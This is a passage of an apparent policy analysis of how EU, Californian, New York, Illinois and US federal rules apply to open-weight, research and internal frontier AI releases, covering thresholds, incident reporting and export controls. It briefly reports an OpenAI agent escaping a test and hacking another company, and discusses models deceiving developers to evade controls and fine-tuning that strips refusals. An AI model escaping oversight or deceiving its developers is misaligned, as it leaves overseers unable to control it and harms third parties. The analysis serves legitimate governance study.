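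The rule could be very hard on a small firm. A Berlin start-up that built a product on a frontier model whose licence excluded Europe would be breaking the licence, and it would also have to evaluate and secure a model it did not train, perhaps without the training records. The rule discourages European firms from using such models commercially, but it does little about individuals who download the weights despite the exclusion.

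The Act legally covers more providers than the Commission can enforce it against in practice. A foreign company with European customers has good reason to answer the Commission, but a laboratory with no staff, assets or sales in the EU could ignore a fine. The Commission's best leverage may be the European firms that want to use the model and need a provider that complies.

### Enforcement since August 2026

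The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models that were on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

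The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The Office expected providers to have prepared their documents, appointed a representative and checked whether their models met the criteria. It has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints, including those from firms that build on other companies' models.

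The Commission required more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It chose developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not replied to informal questions. Copyright compliance and the training-data summary are the two duties that remain for free and open-source models, so an open licence would not have exempted a company from the request. The Commission did not name the companies, and it is not publicly known whether they include laboratories that only publish weights.

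A company that ignores the Commission's first request for information risks a fine only after the Commission sends a second. The Commission does not seem to have used its stronger powers yet. In November, Uuk described an open letter that urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

The Omnibus, in force since 27 July, did not change the definition of market placement, the open-source exemptions, the 10^25 threshold or the fines for model providers. It gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, including the power to inspect business premises. This does not put a company that publishes weights but no system under a new supervisor. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to make a code of practice generally valid across the EU, so the code remains one voluntary way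 to show compliance.

Article 25(4) requires the supplier of a model used in a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical help it will give. The exemption for free and open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models. The European Union has now added fines for breaches, and the duty should apply from December 2027 at the earliest. The duty is poorly suited to open-weight models, because their publishers often do not know who has downloaded them.

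### The institute release and the company release

The company release is the simpler case because the firm publishes the weights in the course of its business, so it places the model on the market when people in the EU can first download it. The training compute is 30 times the systemic-risk threshold, so the permissive licence removes none of the duties. The firm should notify the Commission before or soon after training starts, assess and reduce the risks before the upload, and publish a training-data summary. If it is based outside the EU, it also needs a representative there. The maximum fine is €15 million, since that is more than 3% of the firm's revenue ($6 million).

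Start-ups that build on the company's weights without heavily retraining them have duties only for their own systems. The company is responsible for the model from the start, whereas under China's Interim Measures the first start-up to offer a public service would probably be the first to have any duties.

The institute's duties depend almost entirely on whether publishing the weights is a commercial activity. If it is not, and the institute does not supply the model in any other way, the institute is not a provider and does not have to notify, evaluate or document anything under these rules, whatever the model's capabilities. If it is, and the research exemptions do not apply, the institute has the same duties as the company. The research-only licence adds no duties, because a model trained with 2×10^26 operations could not use the open-source exemption under any licence.

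The institute has a respectable argument, especially if this is a single release with no industrial sponsor. However, a model trained on 100,000 chips is hard to compare with a hobbyist's occasional free release, and the Commission would have a strong reason to claim authority over it. The institute could send the short notification while stating that it does not accept that it is a provider. This would take little effort and give the AI Office a chance to raise concerns before the weights are public.

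## Frontier AI laws in California and New York

The duties in California's frontier AI law, SB 53, apply whether or not a developer is engaged in commercial activity. They depend on how much computation the developer uses, whether it makes the model available to anyone else, and how much revenue it has. Whether EU law covers the institute release, by contrast, may depend on whether a free upload is a commercial activity.

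California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), she made her signature conditional on changes, and on 27 March 2026 she signed an amended version that closely follows California's law. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless blocked by the kind of federal challenge that Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes.

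Both laws mainly require developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risk. They define this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

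### What starts each duty in California

SB 53 covers foundation models, which are AI models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Under AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a foundation model is a frontier model if its training, including any later fine-tuning by the developer, took more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much computation.

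A developer therefore becomes a frontier developer on the first day of a large training run, whatever it plans to do with the model, and it does not have to tell the state. Its duties start at different times, and some apply only to a "large" frontier developer, which had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
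|---|---|---|
| Protect safety staff who report serious dangers | Every frontier developer | From the start of training |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | From the start of training |
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Publish a transparency report | Every frontier developer | Before or at deployment |
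| Add summaries of risk assessments to that report | Large frontier developers | Before or at deployment |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Continuously, with a yearly review |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* emphasises that all frontier developers must publish transparency reports. But a smaller developer's report needs to include only the developer's website and a way to contact them, along with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, none of which concerns safety testing. A model card, the description that developers usually publish with a model, is enough if it contains these items.

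SB 53's fines, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers, and only California's Attorney General can seek them. A smaller developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under it. Safety staff at developers of any size can sue over retaliation.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by unauthorised access to its weights. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An incident like the one in summer 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked another company, might not qualify if nobody was hurt and the agent had not deceived its developer.

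Open weights make incident reporting even harder. Downloading weights the developer published is not unauthorised access, and without usage logs the developer would often learn about an incident from the news.

### Deployment without a sale

SB 53 defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition does not require payment, a continuing service or a business purpose, and a single third party is enough. A developer that uploads weights allows people to do all four. "Modification" and "copying" describe a download better than a chatbot, whose users can't normally copy or modify the model.

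A free upload by a charity is therefore deployment, although it might not count as placing a model on the market in the EU and probably would not make the charity a provider in China. The duty also stays with the developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that firms that only use, host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers under New York's law, which defines the term as California's does. A start-up that turns downloaded weights into a chatbot has no duties under either law.

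The law is less clear if the start-up retrains the model. The count of operations includes the original training run, so even a lightly retrained version might seem to be a new frontier model. But a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, so the better reading is that the start-up would have to use more than 10^26 operations itself. On that reading, someone who used little computing power to remove a model's refusals and then republished it would have no duty to publish a report, and neither would the original developer.

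A developer can publish the transparency report at the same time as the weights, so California's government may not learn of a model until the public does. Under the EU AI Act and China's temporary export registration, the government learns about some models before publication.

### Could a research release avoid the report?

SB 53 does not count access to a model as deployment if it is given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". This exclusion clearly covers sharing a model with security testers, auditors or a contractor that helps train it, even if they receive the weights.

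An institute that publishes weights for research could argue that the exclusion also covers its release. Many of the people who download the model will test it, their findings may help the institute improve it, and the law sets no limit on how many third parties can take part.

That argument is weak for a public download. The exclusion concerns work on the model itself, but most research that uses a model is about something else. A research-only licence would let a biologist use the model to analyse proteins, or a computer scientist train another model on its outputs, and neither would be evaluating it. The exclusion also does not contain the word "research", and courts must interpret SB 53 liberally in line with its purposes. If a research label were enough, any developer could use one to avoid the transparency report.

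An institute would have a better case if it gave the weights only to approved applicants who agreed to evaluate the model and report their findings. A company that opened an unfinished model to everyone as a "research preview" would have a weaker case, because most people would be using the model for their own work, even if their feedback helped the company develop it.

A small institute has little to gain from arguing over the research label, because the required report is so short. A large developer has more to gain, because it would not have to publish summaries of its risk assessments for a release that does not count as deployment.

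### The $500 million test

Under SB 53, a smaller firm that publishes one of the world's most powerful models must list the languages the model supports, but need not reveal whether anyone tested its ability to help with biological weapons. The legislature said in the bill's findings that it wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". It also accepted that models from such companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

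The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, explains that all frontier developers have some basic duties and those with more resources have heavier ones. Legislators raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million as one of several changes to meet opponents' concerns. The firm in the company release, with $200 million in revenue, would have been a large developer under the earlier threshold.

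Anthropic, which supported the bill, argued that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. But the compute threshold already protects most of them, since few can train a model with 10^26 operations. At the efficiency assumed for the institute's run, training the company release takes about 210 million H100 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $420 million, more than twice the firm's yearly revenue, and a firm that can raise that much can probably afford to write a safety plan.

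Revenue is also a poor measure of a young AI company's resources. Investment is not revenue, so a start-up could raise billions of dollars, publish a frontier model and still not count as large. A fast-growing firm counts as large only from the calendar year after its revenue passes $500 million.

Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce made a related objection, that the bill should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with an influential model. They also quoted a warning from the expert group that the governor had set up after vetoing SB 1047, which said that thresholds based on developers' characteristics could miss important AI firms and catch large companies in other industries that were only exploring AI. The first problem does apply to SB 53, but the second hardly arises,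 because a company's revenue matters only if it trains a frontier model. The business groups also asked for lighter penalties and more time to correct violations, so they were not simply asking for stronger rules.

SB 53 does not exempt non-profits or universities, and the University of California supported the bill. An independent institute that relies on grants would usually fall below the revenue threshold, but the law does not define "gross revenues", so there is some doubt about whether grants count.

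Under the law's text, a university institute with no revenue of its own could be a large frontier developer because of the university it belongs to. The law adds the revenue of any affiliate, including whoever controls the developer, to the developer's own, and many large research universities take in well over $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. Legislators may not have intended this result.

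### Reporting on internal use

SB 53 explicitly addresses internal use, which the EU AI Act covers only under a disputed interpretation. A large developer's safety framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally", and how it protects unreleased weights from theft.

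The developer then has to send summaries of its internal-use risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says this duty exists because transparency reports cover only released models, but the most serious risks may appear well before release. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal assessments public. The final law keeps the summaries confidential, limits access to staff who need them and exempts them from public-records requests. Business groups still objected that quarterly reports were unnecessary and that hackers or foreign governments might steal them.

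There is no exception for research. A company that uses a model only to design better training methods is still using it internally, even if it labels that use research.

The duty is limited because the state receives summaries only of the assessments the developer makes. SB 53 sets no method for these assessments and does not define "extensively". A large developer can be fined for breaking a promise in its own framework to make regular assessments, but it can write an undemanding framework. For the firm with the internal model, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.05% of its yearly revenue.

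Smaller frontier developers don't have to send these summaries. If one kept a powerful model in-house, it would have to report any critical safety incident, but otherwise the state might never learn that the model existed.

### California's review of its definitions

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider the views of the open-source community, among others. The department collected public comments until June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The state's official list, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no report filed as of August 2026.

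The review could lead to a higher or lower threshold. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that more developers could pass the threshold as computing technology advances, which is a reason to raise it. But better training methods may let developers build dangerous models with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold or add a capability test.

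For open-weight developers, the definition of "large" matters most. The law directs the department to ensure that the definition covers "well-resourced" developers, so the department could recommend counting investment or spending on computation as well as revenue. The department must also prefer tests that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Developers can estimate training compute in advance, but a private company's revenue is hard for outsiders to check.

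The department can only make recommendations. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General issue regulations changing who the law covered, but legislators removed that power. The required review also does not include the definition of "deploy", so any doubt about research releases will probably remain.

### New York's link to the state

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and the same definition of "deploy". Its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours, and fines for large developers can reach $3 million for repeat violations. It has no section on whistleblowers.

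The RAISE Act covers a frontier model only if someone develops, deploys or runs it at least partly in New York. This condition hardly limits the Act's effect on open-weight models, since people in New York can download them from a public site and run them there. But the Act does not apply to an internal model that a firm trains and uses entirely in California, although it might if some of the firm's engineers work on the model in Manhattan. SB 53 has no equivalent clause, but a court would still expect some connection between the developer and California.

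Large developers also have to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and pay a share of the state's costs for running the disclosure system. The statement lists the company's owners, offices and contacts, but nothing about the model. Because the requirement covers development, the state will know about large developers that never release anything. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will collect the statements and can consider further reporting requirements by regulation.

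### Universities and Empire AI

The RAISE Act exempts "accredited colleges and universities in New York State" to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. Summaries of the law often leave out the location. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, for example, describes the exemption as one for accredited institutions engaged in academic research. As written, the exemption does not cover a university in Massachusetts or Switzerland that publishes a frontier model.

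The exemption depends on the activity as well as the institution. Publishing weights so that other scientists can check a result is probably part of academic research, but offering the same model to businesses for a fee probably is not, even if a university does it. An independent research institute that is not an accredited college does not qualify, even if its work is purely scientific.

The RAISE Act defines a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body, so a state university or government laboratory is arguably not a frontier developer under the act. SB 53 does not define "person".

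New York also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that provides shared computing power to universities. The exemption is not limited to research, so if the consortium itself trained a frontier model and published the weights for any use, the RAISE Act would not apply.

### The text New York replaced

The earlier version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), had no revenue test. It applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computation for training such models. A frontier model was one trained using more than 10^26 operations, with computation costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

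All three test cases would have exceeded the cost test's $100 million threshold. The institute's run is the smallest, at about 139 million hours of computing on H100 chips. At $2 an hour, that costs about $280 million, and the price would have to fall below 72 cents an hour to bring the total under the threshold. Later runs of the same size could have fallen below it, since the same number of operations costs less as chips improve.

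Under the 2025 text, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. Distillation means training a smaller model with a larger one, or on its outputs, to reach similar capabilities. At the same $2 an hour, $5 million pays for about 3.6×10^24 operations, less than 4% of the ordinary threshold. The rule would therefore have covered some models that were nearly as capable as frontier models but much cheaper to run. However, a laboratory also had to have spent more than $100 million in total, so a small one that distilled a single model for $5 million would not have been covered. The amended law doesn't mention distillation.

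The biggest difference for internal models was in the definition of "deploy", which included the developer's own use. It excluded use for training, developing or evaluating the model itself, and for evaluating other frontier models. It did not exclude using one model to help develop another, so a company whose staff used a model to build its successor would have deployed that model.

Before it was amended, the RAISE Act required a developer to publish a safety protocol and implement appropriate safeguards before deployment. The developer's testing procedure had to consider whether people could modify the model in ways that would increase the risk of critical harm, which is especially relevant to open weights. The act banned any deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to enforce the ban. Fines could have reached $10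 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Neither the amended RAISE Act nor SB 53 bans any release, however dangerous the model, though a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework.

The older text also defined incidents more broadly. It counted a model acting on its own without a user's request as an incident if this gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even when nobody was hurt.

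The 2025 version would have done more about the releases considered here. It attached substantial duties to a company's release and treated most internal use as deployment. The amended version covers more developers because it removes the exemption for universities outside New York and drops the $100 million spending test. But most of the developers it adds would only have to publish a short description and report incidents, and they would face no fine for doing neither.

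There is still a reasonable argument for removing the ban. The 2025 law did not define "unreasonable risk", so a developer deciding whether to publish weights would have had to guess how a court would apply the phrase to every later use of the model. Some developers might have withheld safe models. However, New York could have removed the ban without adding a revenue test or excluding internal use from the definition of "deploy".

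### Illinois

Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that large developers have until 2028 to publish a framework and arrange yearly independent audits. California's bill once included audits, but legislators removed them.

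The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the Illinois Senate, has the same thresholds as the California and New York laws but a wider exclusion from "deploy". It excludes access given mainly for "researching, developing, or evaluating the frontier model". An institute that releases a model under a research-only licence would therefore have a better argument that it has not deployed the model. The research must still be about the model, so a licence that allows any scientific use might not be narrow enough. The Illinois text has no exemption for universities.

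MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three laws as the basis for a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the laws already function as a national standard, because frontier developers operate nationwide. If so, the $500 million threshold is part of that standard, and open-weight companies below it have few duties in any of the three states.

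### The three test cases in California and New York

| Case | California | New York from 2027 | New York's 2025 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute release | Short transparency report and incident reports, or full duties if its university is large | Exempt if at an accredited New York university and part of academic research | Exempt if at an accredited university and part of academic research |
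| The company release | Short transparency report and incident reports | The same | Safety protocol, safeguards and a possible ban |
| The internal model | Safety framework, internal-use summaries and incident reports | The same, plus a disclosure statement, if linked to the state | Safety protocol and safeguards once in use |

Under California's law, the institute deploys its model when it uploads the weights, and the research-only licence probably does not change that. It should publish a model card that covers the required items. If the institute belongs to a university with more than $500 million in revenue, it also needs a safety framework and must include risk assessments in its report, or it could be fined. Under New York's law, the institute's location matters more than its revenue. A private university elsewhere that published the same weights would have much the same duties as under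 California's law.

The company release shows the clearest gap in both states' laws. The firm is a frontier developer from the start of training and deploys the model when it publishes the weights, so both laws cover it. But because its revenue is $200 million, it does not have to assess catastrophic risk, describe any tests or write a safety framework. In the EU, the same firm would have to evaluate the model and reduce its risks before publishing the weights.

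California's law places more requirements on the internal model than on the company release, even though nobody outside the firm can use the internal model. Because the firm has $2 billion in revenue, it must have a framework and send the state regular summaries of its risk assessments, whether or not it calls the work research. It must publish a transparency report only if it gives third parties access for a purpose other than helping to develop or evaluate the model. New York's RAISE Act adds similar duties if the firm develops or runs the model even partly in New York.

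## US export controls and federal bills

The federal government has no frontier-safety law like SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Its export controls can apply to an AI model but largely stop applying once the developer publishes the weights. Members of Congress have also drafted bills that would regulate frontier developers directly and override much of what the states have done.

### How publication takes a model outside export law

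The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exporting goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which set out the detailed rules. Exports include sending a file abroad and giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which is known as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

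Section 734.7 of the regulations excludes technology and software made available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. Posting them on a public website is enough to qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links the exclusion to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. The exclusion also has a practical reason, since requiring a licence for a file that anyone can download would achieve very little.

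Unlike China's draft catalogue, the US regulations do not require a licence for the first publication of a model's weights. On the usual reading, publishing the weights itself removes them from the rules, so only a company that keeps its weights secret has to consider export law whenever it sends them abroad.

The exclusion covers only what the developer publishes, so unpublished training code remains subject to the regulations. Weights may not qualify either if their licence forbids redistribution. Commerce could also narrow the exclusion by adding an exception for model weights, like the existing one for some published encryption software, though this would meet free-speech objections.

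### The 2023 reporting duty and the 2025 rule on weights

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests.

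The reporting duty started with training, so it applied whether a company meant to sell the model, publish it or keep it in-house. But the order referred to companies, so it is doubtful whether a university had to report. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no federal duty to report large training runs has replaced it.

The second measure was an export control. CEPA's *Curbing Code*, written while officials were still designing the control, expected them to base it on computing power and asked how the United States could restrict the movement of software, particularly open-source software. On 13 January 2025, BIS issued a rule that created a new control category, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, again with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The rule excluded published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this exclusion for leaving most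 open-source development outside the controls.

Like China's draft, the 2025 rule was therefore stricter about a private deal with one foreign customer than about a worldwide release.

Sources disagree about what happened to the rule. According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS rescinded it in May 2025. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes an announcement that Commerce *would* rescind it, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing it. Most likely, BIS announced the withdrawal and stopped enforcing the rule without formally repealing it. Either way, developers do not have to follow it.

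### The June 2026 orders

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown, the letter required a licence before Anthropic exported either model or gave any foreign person access to it, including its own foreign employees in the United States. A US company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic considered the reported weaknesses minor and also present in other companies' models.

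Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June a second letter allowed certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 but kept the restriction on Fable 5. The department dropped the requirement for both models on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the third letter, under which a licence was "no longer required", and Digital Policy Alert gives the same end date for the directive.

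The first letter was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for particular transactions. According to Just Security, the department has often sent such letters about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. The breadth of this letter was new, as it applied to every foreign national.

Lutnick cited a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military-intelligence services. Harvard Law Review points out that the regulation concerns a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, which makes it an odd basis for excluding a user in Canada or France.

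It was harder to decide whether using a hosted model is an export, because the user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the weights or source code. BIS published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside its rules. Mayer Brown adds that a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access. The bill's supporters therefore seem to think BIS lacks that power now.

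Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability through distillation with only hosted access. Harvard Law Review compares this with reconstructing source code from object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can partly do so, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison seems fair, though distillation may now be easier than reconstructing source code.

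An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. The Commerce Department withdrew the requirement a week later, so the court may never rule on that argument.

The Commerce Department's position would be stronger if it sent a similar letter about unpublished weights. The weights are the model itself, and Harvard Law Review accepts that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. It is less clear whether a letter could stop a developer from publishing weights. Commerce could argue that uploading them to a site open to foreigners is an export. The developer could answer that the upload publishes the weights and so takes them outside the regulations.

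Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a general control once it has decided which technical features concern it. The control would use a holding category for newly identified technologies, and companies would know in advance which models need a licence. But it would again favour open release unless BIS also changed the exclusion for published technology.

### Export controls before and after release

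Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work after publication if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

Before publication, the government could apply controls to the developer, because it holds the only authorised copies of the model and officials know whom to contact. A licence requirement at this stage could delay a release while someone tests the model, provided that publication did not end the government's authority.

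Once a model's weights are published, controls on the file are nearly useless, so the government has to look for other things that users still need from someone else. The largest models need expensive chips, which the United States already controls, and a foreign group without them may have to rent computing power. A user may also want unpublished training methods or an engineer's help in adapting the model. Controls on these can slow a foreign military or a large criminal group. They are much less effective for smaller models, which people can run on ordinary computers.

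Just Security has also published two objections to export controls on open models. The first is that developers would have to check who their users are, which would end open access. The second is that the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. The second objection is particularly serious if the aim is safety, because an American who uses a model to attack a hospital in Ohio has not exported anything.

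### Two House bills

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). On 23 July they introduced its core as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes the bill as the draft without its sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research funding.

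Both use the 10^26 threshold and, like SB 53, treat a company as a frontier developer once it starts training. They differ on which developers have the heavier duties.

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a frontier model and had more than $50 million in revenue last year | Trains a frontier model |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in revenue last year | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
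| Very large frontier developer | No such category | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| Outside review | Licensed verifier for large developers | Yearly audit for large developers, plus a licensed verifier for very large ones |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

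The FRONTIER Act's spending test partly closes the gap that California's revenue test leaves for well-funded start-ups. Under the federal bill, such a company would count as large if it had some revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI. A laboratory funded entirely by grants or investment, with less than $50 million in revenue over three years, would still avoid the heavier duties however much it spent.

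Some duties in both bills apply before any release. A large developer would have to publish a safety framework that covers how it decides whether to use a model internally. The FRONTIER Act would also require it to send the government a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months, and to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model. For very large developers, the licensed verifier would have to assess internal use as well as public releases.

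Every frontier developer, whatever its size, would have to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a model. The bills define "deploy" much as California does, so a free upload counts, but they exempt access given to develop or evaluate the model. The FRONTIER Act limits this exemption to access whose "primary purpose" is development or evaluation. The earlier draft omits those words, which might make it slightly easier for a research release to qualify.

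The FRONTIER Act defines a safety incident more broadly than California's law does. The Act's definition includes loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt, so a developer would probably have had to report an escape like the one in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face.

### Open weights and universities

Neither bill exempts open weights. Both mention them mainly in the definition of a "substantial modification", which lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a deployment change that calls for a new risk assessment. A company that offers a model through an API and publishes the weights six months later might therefore have to issue a second report. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write the criteria.

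Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* supports including open models in the review. Some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged copying from American ones, and the article describes an industry campaign against those restrictions. It agrees with the campaign that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but rejects exempting them from duties to reduce risk.

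Universities have no exemption either. The FRONTIER Act applies to an "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce". Bills use this phrase to show that they stay within Congress's constitutional power to regulate commerce between states and with other countries, so it serves a different purpose from the EU's requirement of a commercial activity. American courts interpret that power broadly. A university that buys computing time from a company in another state and publishes a model for the whole country would have difficulty arguing that the phrase excludes it.

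The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to amend the Act to cover dangerous models trained below the compute threshold.

### Powers to stop a release

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act goes further than any of the state laws. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

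An order could stop a developer from uploading weights, but it could not recall weights already public. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. By default, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Someone with no connection to the developer who had already downloaded the weights would apparently not be bound.

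The power is also useful only if the Secretary knows about a release in time. A smaller developer could publish its transparency report with the weights, and would have no earlier duty to tell the government about the model. Large developers would have to register, but the registration identifies the company and its owners, not its models.

Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under Section 8. That would make a repeat of the June letter harder, because an order would need written reasons and the developer could ask for a hearing. Commerce could try to avoid these limits by citing another ground, such as diversion to a foreign military.

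Senators are negotiating a bill that would give the government a similar power. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites a Reuters report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are leading the talks. Their draft would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court.

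The negotiators had published no text when Stan wrote in September. A design duty would presumably start during development, while the blocking power concerns release. It is unknown how the draft would treat internal use, open weights and universities. The draft would apply to the most advanced models, and Reuters named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies that have them. If the final definition is that narrow, an open-weight developer slightly behind those three might have no duties.

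### What would happen to state laws

All three proposals would override (pre-empt) state laws. The Great American AI Act draft would do so for three years, barring states from specifically regulating the development of AI models but leaving them free to regulate what happens on or after deployment. SB 53 covers both stages. Its duty to publish a safety framework concerns development, but its transparency report is due at deployment, so that requirement might survive.

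Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the California, New York and Illinois laws as "federalized", with state attorneys general keeping a role in enforcement. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft would turn the current minimum for state laws into a federal maximum.

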